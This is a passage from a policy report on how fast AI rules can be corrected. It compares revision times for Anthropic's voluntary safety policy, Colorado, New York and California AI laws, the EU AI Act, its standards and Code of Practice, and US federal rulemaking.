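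His account is partly a defence of his own work, and critics can fairly reply that Anthropic benefited for two years from looking more firmly committed than it was. The delay is still informative, because a change that a senior employee considered urgent took about a year even though it needed no legislative vote or agency consultation. The obstacles included the difficulty of designing a replacement and the expectations of people who had trusted the old promise.

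By the earlier formula, a rule that suits the technology for 12 months is out of date about 9 percent of the time if repair takes 37 days, as it did for the unclear wording in version 3.0. If repair takes a year, the slower of the two speeds, the rule is out of date half the time. The median interval of 44 days therefore greatly overstates how fast Anthropic can fix a serious design fault.

### Separate documents for the law

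Anthropic no longer relies mainly on its voluntary policy to meet its legal duties. In a footnote to version 3.4, it explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and that it addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in "separate compliance frameworks". It has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. The voluntary policy may still help satisfy some legal requirements, but Anthropic addresses additional or different requirements in another document.

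The split lets Anthropic keep its policy focused on the dangers it considers most serious and experiment with Risk Reports without checking every sentence against several laws. Anthropic can also rewrite a voluntary goal without necessarily changing the document that California's Attorney General can enforce.

But the split makes the voluntary record much weaker evidence about law. Anthropic wrote the first four versions before any of the duties in California, New York or the European Union applied. The other five date from a period when it has used separate documents for those duties. So none of the nine shows how readily a company revises a framework written mainly to satisfy a statute, and they are even weaker evidence of how quickly a legislature would amend the statute.

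Companies may well revise their compliance frameworks more cautiously. SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes is not a great burden. The penalty for breaking a published promise is a stronger reason for caution, because it encourages lawyers to promise little. A company could then keep its ambitious goals in the voluntary document, where it can drop them, and put few commitments in the enforceable one. If that happens, the laws will have locked in the less useful half of the framework. This prediction is based on incentives, and testing it would require comparing the two kinds of document over several years.

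In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still has choices to make, including how detailed company frameworks must be. They warn that the state's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risks "for years to come". If officials accept vague compliance documents in the first years, companies will have a precedent to cite when someone later asks for more detail.

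Karnofsky's experience suggests that laws will be even slower to change than company frameworks. Statutes also create expectations that make them hard to change, and legislators have to assemble a majority as well. But people expect a legislature to amend its laws, and seldom accuse it of breaking a promise when it does.

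## How quickly legislatures have changed AI laws

Legislatures have rewritten several prominent AI laws within two years of passing them, which should ease fears that early rules will be permanent. But they nearly always acted before companies had begun to work under the duties in question, so the record is poor evidence that lawmakers can repair a law that companies already follow.

| Change | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
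|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado postpones its AI law | Governor signs the law, 17 May 2024 | Governor signs the delay, 28 August 2025 | 468 |
| Colorado replaces the law | Governor signs the law, 17 May 2024 | Governor signs the replacement, 14 May 2026 | 727 |
| New York amends the RAISE Act | Governor signs the act, 19 December 2025 | Governor signs the amendments, 27 March 2026 | 98 |
| EU amends the AI Act | Commission proposes changes, 19 November 2025 | Lawmakers adopt them, 29 June 2026 | 222 |
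| The same, counted from the start of the AI Act | Act enters into force, 1 August 2024 | Lawmakers adopt the changes, 29 June 2026 | 697 |
| California moves from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Governor vetoes SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | Governor signs SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 365 |

The intervals in the table start from different events, so they don't rank the legislatures by speed. Only the New York and California laws are about safety frameworks. Colorado's is about discrimination, and the part of the AI Act that the EU postponed covers uses such as hiring and policing. The Colorado and EU cases are still relevant because they show what it takes for lawmakers to change an AI law.

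### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that build or use such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning worse treatment of people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Companies using them would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and tell the state's Attorney General within 90 days if they found discrimination. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), the official record, lists the final votes as 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, four weeks after the bill's introduction.

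Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's SB 24-205 when he signed it. *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah, 2024) reports that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. According to the Colorado Sun (2026), Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, almost immediately signed a letter promising to revisit it. The officials best placed to change the law therefore agreed from the start that it needed changes, and they had 20 months before any company had to comply.

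Negotiations between businesses and consumer advocates over Colorado's AI law failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. With the law's duties five months away, legislators settled for delaying them from 1 February 2026 to 30 June in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). Plural Policy's legislative tracker entry for the bill, *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), shows that it went from introduction to signature in three days.

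Polis then formed a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders. He released its draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reports that the company made six constitutional claims, arguing, for example, that the law forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice and wrongly exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later, with all parties' agreement, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

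The replacement, SB 26-189, was then introduced and signed within two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records its introduction on 1 May, its final passage on 12 May and Polis's signature on 14 May, 47 days before the old duties were due to begin. The House passed it by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, a combined 91 to 7, compared with 69 to 29 for the law it replaced.

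The new law drops most of the duties to prevent discrimination and focuses on informing people about decisions made with AI. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a privacy group's critical account, reports that the law removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, companies must notify people when AI will materially influence an important decision, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The law is broader in one respect, because it ended conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

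Accounts differ on why the legislature finally acted. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) cites industry's objections and xAI's lawsuit. The National Law Review partly credits pressure from the Trump administration. Rodriguez took some of the blame at the signing, calling his earlier law "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

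The lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because the promise to revise the law was nearly two years old and Polis's draft was public before xAI sued. The lawsuit and the approach of 30 June may both have helped end the stalemate. But none of these explanations involves evidence about how the law worked in practice, since no company ever had to follow it.

Even the new law may not be enforceable when it takes effect. The judge's order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the 2026 session, and it appears to give xAI until 28 days after Weiser issues his final rules to seek its injunction. Weiser's office published proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The statute requires final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start. If Weiser takes until then, xAI can wait until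 late January to file, and Weiser will have to ignore any violation that happens before the judge rules. EPIC thinks the new law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions the company had attacked.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it in the new year. The amended version became law 98 days later. The law firm Cooley compared the two texts in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the changes were large:

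| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Outside audit of compliance | Every year | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A section of its own | Removed |
| Developers covered | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in all | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
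| Severe harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Public report on each new frontier model | Not required | Required |

A few of these changes made the law stricter. It now covers somewhat smaller disasters, and developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But other changes removed the bans and audits that would have limited what a company could do.

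The 98 days measure how quickly a legislature can carry out a bargain it has already made, not how quickly it can discover a mistake, because Hochul had set out her concerns before that period began. The change took 288 days counting from 12 June 2025, when the Senate passed the original bill.

California had enacted SB 53 in September, so by December New York lawmakers could copy a law that developers would have to follow anyway. Having the same rules in both states saves companies money and makes their reports easier to compare. But nobody had learned whether yearly audits catch anything, because New York dropped them before the first one took place. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), however, the act's sponsors presented the signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

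### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers, and most were due to begin on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. Companies and member states complained, and on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

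According to Cooley (2026), the Omnibus delayed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also removed an overlap that would have put makers of AI-enabled machinery under two sets of safety rules for the same product.

The European Parliament and the Council of member states rejected some of the Commission's proposed relaxations. Some companies can judge for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed exempting these systems from registration, but lawmakers kept the requirement and only simplified the procedure. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The final text bans AI systems that produce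 child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

The EU postponed its high-risk duties only five weeks before they were due to begin, when the standards were still not ready. Until then, companies had to prepare for the original deadline, even though they had good reason to think it would move.

### California

California's history is different because its first attempt, SB 1047, never became law. It was very easy to change as a bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments between 20 March and 22 August 2024, about one every 17 days. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted in R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he said that AI regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

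Newsom then gathered a group of AI researchers and other experts to propose an alternative. Their final report, published in June 2025, put most weight on transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that in July Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around those findings. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), before Wiener added most of the provisions the law is now known for.

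Legislators weakened the bill again before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Developers would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services only confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used solely inside the company, instead of publishing the assessments. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto and 600 days after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

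California's history is the most orderly of the four, since experts studied the problem between the vetoed bill and the one that became law. It is also the least relevant to lock-in, because a veto leaves no law to undo. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and then come to share the experts' preference for transparency, he would have had to persuade the legislature to undo a law it had just passed. Colorado's experience suggests that this could have taken much longer than a year.

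### Whether lawmakers learned anything

One way to tell whether lawmakers changed a law because they had learned something or because they gave in to pressure is to compare what they knew when they passed it with what they knew when they changed it.

The EU had the clearest reason to change its law, because the standards were verifiably late and a company could hardly prove compliance without them. But the delay mainly allowed more time and left open whether the high-risk duties are well designed. The machinery overlap is a better example of lawmakers finding and correcting an error. California's lawmakers had the experts' report, and New York's had another state's law to copy. Colorado's had been through two failed negotiations and a lawsuit and had a text that both sides could accept, but they knew little more about AI and discrimination than they had in 2024.

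Critics of the companies can therefore read most of this record as weakness. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and Colorado dropped its duty of care, before either applied. New York and California both cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by 90 percent. Colorado State Representative Javier Mabrey voted for SB 26-189 because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he told colleagues that the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people. On this view, the problem is that laws are too easy to amend, so companies can get a strong one rewritten before anyone sees whether it works.

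The critics are right that most of the changes helped the companies, but that alone does not show that lawmakers gave way. Lawmakers who were learning would also have loosened the first drafts if those were too burdensome. The vote margins in Colorado are also hard to explain by lobbying alone. A coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed the new law as a "good first step", and Rodriguez said of the compromise, "Everybody lost and everybody won". In Brussels, lawmakers rejected some of the proposed relief and added a new ban.

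Pressure is still the better explanation for New York's changes, and probably for much of what happened in Colorado. Both states removed safeguards without evidence that the safeguards had failed, and the people asking for the changes had a direct interest in the outcome. The EU's changes owed more to a real practical problem, although companies benefited from the delay.

Lawmakers' reasons for giving way matter little to the narrower question of lock-in. A legislature that drops a rule because companies complain is clearly able to drop it. That is some reassurance for anyone who feared that burdensome early rules would be impossible to change, but much less for people who fear that weak rules will last, because every state law in this group ended up lighter in most respects than the version before it.

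The cases also don't show how often legislatures correct AI laws, because they stand out as laws that changed. A fair estimate would have to include the AI laws with known faults that nobody reopened, which people are much less likely to write about.

### Duties that companies already follow

A start date puts pressure on legislators as well as companies. Colorado postponed its law 157 days before the first deadline and replaced it 47 days before the second, and the EU finished its changes with less than a week left. Once a duty applies, that pressure disappears, and legislators can leave a bad rule in place for another year because no deadline forces them to defend it. Companies have also paid to comply by then and may no longer care enough to fight the rule. But people can also see how the rule works in practice, so legislators could amend it for better reasons than Colorado or New York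 had.

Some companies must have spent money preparing for the Colorado and EU duties, particularly since the changes came so close to the deadlines, but preparing for a rule is different from running a business under it. In New York, companies knew from the day the bill was signed that the text would change.

The Omnibus changed two rules already in force. Since 2 February 2025, companies that build or use AI systems had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough. After 540 days, the Omnibus softened this into a duty under which the Commission and member states support companies in developing that knowledge. Cooley thinks the substance of the obligation remains, but that companies now have less to prove. The Omnibus also added a ban on sexual images to the list of prohibited practices, which had applied since the same date.

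So lawmakers can loosen or tighten an AI rule that is in force, but these were easy cases. A company loses nothing when a training requirement becomes less strict, and few respectable companies would publicly defend the product affected by the new ban. Neither change required lawmakers to replace a costly system that companies and officials had built their routines around.

The duties most like safety frameworks have changed much less. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus did not change them, although it gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers to supervise systems that a company builds on its own models. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and seems not to have been amended in its first year. California's legislature passed a related law, SB 813, in September 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), it adds a new chapter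 to the state's Government Code. The California Senate describes it as a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, so it adds to SB 53 without changing developers' existing duties.

It is too early to call either law locked in. SB 53 has been in force for one legislative session, and the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

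California may soon provide a proper test, because its governor now wants more than SB 53 requires. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) call SB 53 a set of "baseline requirements". Two months later, his office published *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement about "mandatory safety standards". But changing SB 53 itself would still take a vote of the legislature.

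SB 53's history suggests roughly how long that might take. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates its introduction to 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it 265 days later, and it took effect 94 days after that. An amendment that moved at the same pace from January 2027 would apply from about the start of 2028. By the earlier formula, a rule that suits the technology for 12 months would again be out of date half the time, compared with two thirds of the time at Colorado's speed and 21 percent at New York's. All three figures are optimistic, because they leave out the time needed to notice a problem and assume that legislators will be as willing to reopen a law that companies have adapted to as they were to change one that had not yet taken effect.

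## How codes, standards and update clauses are revised

Several instruments sit between a company's own policy and a statute, and officials can change them without passing a new law. They include technical standards, the EU's Code of Practice, and update clauses, which tell officials to review a rule or let them alter part of it. In theory these instruments answer the fear of lock-in, because lawmakers can keep the statute general and leave the details to something easier to correct, but officials have barely used them. Most are too new to judge, but the European Commission has not used one important power despite requests to do so, and European AI standards have taken longer to write than some AI laws.

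### How a European standard comes about

A harmonised standard is a technical text that companies can follow to show that they comply with an EU law. The European Commission first asks for a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the organisations through which 34 national bodies write common European standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the AI standards with experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. The national bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment, and normally a formal vote on the final text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the Commission then checks the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

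Companies care most about the citation. Following a standard is voluntary, but if a high-risk system conforms to a cited standard, officials must presume under the Act that it meets the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its revised request. For example, the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out how to build and maintain one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard written to support the Act.

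EN 18286 is also the only one to have completed every step. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to a regularly updated guide from Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

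The process took about 41 months from request to citation. About 29 months passed before the enquiry opened, and the formal steps took the remaining 349 days. The 349 days are the better guide to how long a correction would take, because a committee revising a standard already has a text but still has to consult, approve and wait for the Commission.

### Why the AI Act's standards were late

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC missed that date, and in June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August. The new deadline was optimistic, since Euronews (2025) had reported in April that CEN-CENELEC did not expect to finish until 2026.

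The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith lists several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the timetable was tight from the start, and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 also had to find consensus in one of the largest and most varied committees in European standardisation. It could not simply adopt existing international standards, because they did not cover parts of the AI Act.

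In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

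If the committee skipped the vote, it would publish a text that reviewers had already found fault with, assuming the text would not be locked in and could be fixed soon afterwards. JTC 21 did promise to start on the next version immediately. But by the time that version is ready, companies will have paid to comply with the first one, and they will enjoy its presumption of conformity until it is replaced. EN 18286 seems to have avoided this shortcut, since Lumenova AI describes a revised text that went through formal approval.

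The faster process has produced few standards. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one cited standard, with the rest still in development. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness also matters for later corrections, because outsiders who cannot follow the drafting will find it harder to spot mistakes.

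The delay also helped bring about the Digital Omnibus, as lawmakers acknowledged in the recitals of its final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Leaving the details to a more flexible instrument helps little if companies cannot comply until those details exist.

### What happens to a standard later

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years, when its national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. They normally confirm a standard that people still use and nobody asks to change. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also work to a five-year limit. ISO's main standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023, so its first review could come as late as 2028.

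A committee must review a standard at least every five years, and it can start sooner if its members agree that something is wrong. Confirmation is weak evidence for or against lock-in, since members may confirm a text because it works well or because nobody has had time to rewrite it.

A new version of a harmonised standard also needs a new citation. The Commission does update its lists of cited standards in other fields. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) amended a 2021 decision on standards for medical devices, covering subjects from sterilisation to neurosurgical implants. So an EU citation is not permanent, although we can't tell from one amendment how long the old versions had been out of date.

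None of this applies to frontier models yet. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Counting from the Code's publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office can also propose a faster procedure, or issue guidance that clarifies a term without reopening the text. Companies that have signed the Code already discuss its use with the Office in a taskforce, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Code seems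 not to have changed so far.

A new edition would bind only the companies that sign it. The Commission promises to show signatories any update and invite them to sign, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time. A developer that dislikes a stricter edition can therefore refuse it, but must then prove compliance in another way and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. The AI Office can probably make the Code clearer or lighter without much trouble. But it would not want many large developers to leave at once, so it will have to bargain to make the Code stricter.

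The Code is still easier to replace than a harmonised standard, partly because it has less legal weight. Only a cited standard gives the presumption of conformity. If the Commission turns the Code into a standard, developers will gain certainty, but the text will take longer to correct.

### The power to move a threshold

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted by lawmakers. This power is broader than the one Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, which would have let an agency only raise the threshold.

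Article 97 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or extend that period to six. The act can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Otherwise the power lasts until August 2029, then renews for another five years unless one of them objects.

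This is much less work than amending the Act, but the Commission has not done it. The version of the Act that applied on 27 July 2026, almost two years after it entered into force, still set the threshold at 10^25. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the number reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. He reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

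This is the nearest thing to lock-in among these instruments. People have identified a problem and the Commission has a simple legal tool for fixing it, but that doesn't prove lock-in. A company planning a long training run wants to know which rules will apply when it ends, and moving the threshold often would make that harder to predict. Critics would also need to propose a better trigger that passes the remediability test.

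The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold individually if it is just as capable as those above it, which limits the damage from a threshold that is too high. It may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A threshold that is too low mostly burdens developers whose models are no longer exceptional.

### Scheduled reviews

In its original form, Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 the Commission must also examine several narrower matters, such as whether the AI Office has enough power. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and the Act's enforcement by August 2031. The yearly review does not cover the duties of frontier developers, so the Commission may not evaluate those duties as a whole until 2029,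 four years after they began to apply.

The European Commission has carried out the yearly review once. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly ten months after the Act's first anniversary. Officials had consulted member states and studied 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, about 30 percent of which deserved a closer look. The officials found one possible gap in the bans, for systems that produce the kinds of sexual material the Omnibus later prohibited. On nearly everything else, they thought it was too early to decide because companies and authorities had little experience with the rules.

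Timing was part of the difficulty. The incident data stopped in May 2025, less than four months after the bans began to apply, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. Reviewers working this early will almost always recommend waiting. They would have better evidence much later, but by then companies would have had longer to get used to the rule.

Lawmakers adopted that ban 40 days after the Commission's report and mentioned the yearly review when they explained why. But the review probably deserves little credit for their speed, because they could add the ban to the Omnibus, which had been before them for seven months by then and was already close to adoption. The Commission could not have added the ban alone, because only legislation can change the list of banned practices.

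The Commission has more freedom with the list of high-risk uses, which it can amend by delegated act within eight fixed areas such as employment. To add a use, it must show that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The second condition stops the Commission from dropping a use merely because the burden of regulating it outweighs the benefit. This partly supports Ball's suspicion that governments find it easier to add rules than to remove them, though the Commission has not yet tried to add or remove a use.

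The American clauses are newer. Developers can carry out SB 53's yearly framework review on their own, but the Department of Technology's recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, take effect only if the legislature acts on them. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will have a new office for frontier AI, can change its regulations without a vote, but it has had no chance to do so because the RAISE Act is not yet in effect. Colorado's attorney general has 143 days to finalize his proposed AI rules, so a reasonable guess is that a simple change in New York would take about five months.

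| Instrument | Scheduled interval | Fastest observed revision | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Yearly review under SB 53 | 27 days (Anthropic's voluntary policy) | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every two years | None yet | The AI Office, then each company that signs |
| Harmonised AI standard | At most five years | None yet; the first one needed 349 days from enquiry to citation | National standards bodies, then the Commission |
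| EU compute threshold (10^25) | None; "when necessary" | None yet | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Text of the AI Act | Yearly for two lists; whole Act by August 2029 | 222 days from proposal to adoption | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| New York's regulations | None | None yet | Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 | Yearly recommendations from January 2027 | None yet | California's legislature and governor |

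### One outdated test, four routes

Suppose a company policy, a code, a standard and a statute all require developers to give their models the same multiple-choice biology exam. On 1 January 2027, researchers show that almost every new model passes it, so it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and they have a better test ready. A developer releases a frontier model at the end of every February, May, August and November. How many of its models come out before each instrument requires the better test?

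- **Company policy.** If the company moves as fast as Anthropic did when it clarified its AI research threshold, it finishes in 37 days, before the first release. If the change turns into an argument about the whole policy, as it did for Karnofsky, it takes a year and four models come out.
- **Code.** The first Code took roughly nine months to draft. If the AI Office starts at once and works at that speed, a new edition is ready in October 2027, after three releases. If the Office waits for the review due in July 2027, the new edition arrives in April 2028, after five.
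- **Standard.** Allow six months for drafting and then the 349 days that EN 18286 needed. The new standard gets its citation in June 2028, after six releases. If the committee does nothing until a five-year review in July 2031, the citation comes at the end of 2032, after 24.
- **Statute.** A bill that moves as fast as SB 53 takes effect around the end of December 2027, after four releases. At the speed with which Colorado replaced its law, it takes until the end of 2028, and eight models come out.

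Several of these numbers are guesses, and the release schedule is invented. The surprising result, that a determined legislature can be faster than a standards committee working normally, depends less on them. By the earlier formula, a test that stays useful for 12 months would be out of date about 59 percent of the time if each repair took as long as the standard does here, and 50 percent of the time if each repair took a year, as with the statute. People who recommend moving details out of statutes for flexibility should therefore be careful about where the details go.

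A developer can also run the better test while the old one is still compulsory. It wastes some money on the old test, which provides no useful information, but its safety does not suffer. The danger comes from developers that do only what the rules require and can truthfully report that their models passed.

### Whether officials use the clauses they have

Older laws suggest that an update clause often fails to produce an update. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972. The Treasury can change this threshold by regulation, but it was still $10,000 in 2025, after inflation had removed more than 80 percent of its value. The police find the extra reports useful, so forgetfulness is not the whole explanation. The threshold of 10^25 operations may also stay unchanged as cheaper computing brings increasingly ordinary models above it.

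The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a review clause much like the AI Act's. In its first report, in June 2020, the Commission called it premature to draw definite conclusions. It did not propose changing the law's text until 2025, seven years after the law began to apply. Two examples cannot show how often such clauses fail, and officials may leave a law unchanged after a review because it works well. But both examples are consistent with what has happened under the AI Act, where the first yearly review mostly recommended waiting.

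Deadlines are of limited help, since the standards bodies missed two and the Commission was late with its first yearly report. Still, a deadline makes it clear when a body has failed to act, which the phrase "when necessary" does not. The delegated power over the frontier threshold has no deadline, but lawmakers set one in the Omnibus for a different delegated power. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must adopt acts by 2 August 2027 under a clause that limits the AI Act's duties for products where other EU safety law already gives equal protection. Manufacturers benefit from that change and will notice if it is late.

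An update clause usefully removes a procedural obstacle, but officials still have to want the change. These clauses are therefore weak protection against lock-in caused by neglect or by companies defending a rule they like. A stronger clause would force a decision, for example by making a threshold expire unless officials renewed it, or by requiring the legislature to vote on its agency's recommendations. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does this for its compute threshold.

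## Whether US federal rules harden once adopted

US federal agencies have written binding rules by roughly the same procedure since 1946, which provides decades of evidence, compared with only a few years for AI law. In the programmes that scholars have traced, agencies revised most of their rules, usually because they or the affected companies had noticed a problem and almost never because of a formal review. Small repairs can be quick, but a large change that will be challenged in court can take many years, and some badly outdated rules have lasted half a century.

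Federal agency rules make up most of federal law by number. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) reports that in 2001 Congress passed 136 laws and agencies issued 3,453 rules.

### How an agency makes a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency has to publish its proposal, let the public comment in writing, and publish the final rule with an explanation. Lubbers (2010), in *The US Rulemaking Process*, calls this "notice-and-comment" procedure the minimum for most significant rules. Courts, presidents and Congress have added to it since, and an important rule now goes through about seven steps:

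1. The agency gathers evidence, drafts a proposal and estimates its costs and benefits.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments.
4. Staff read the comments, answer the important ones and revise the text.
5. OIRA reviews the rule again.
6. The agency publishes the final rule and its reasons.
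7. Opponents ask the agency to reconsider, or sue.

An agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule normally has to repeat the whole rulemaking process, and courts check its reasons for loosening a rule as well as for tightening one. In 1981, for example, President Reagan's officials withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal two years later because the officials had not explained it properly.

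An agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause", such as when a change is trivial or waiting would harm the public. It can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect after a few months unless somebody objects. Rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the whole procedure.

### The ossification thesis

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become so burdensome since the mid-1970s that it was "ossifying", a word he credited to Donald Elliott, a former lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, trace the argument to three causes.

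McGarity and his allies mostly blame the courts. From the early 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at whether an agency had considered the alternatives and justified its choice in detail. Agencies compiled enormous records to protect themselves. The White House added its own review, and Congress required further analyses. McGarity thought agencies would therefore regulate less, take longer, abandon more proposals, and turn to informal guidance that avoids the rulemaking procedure.

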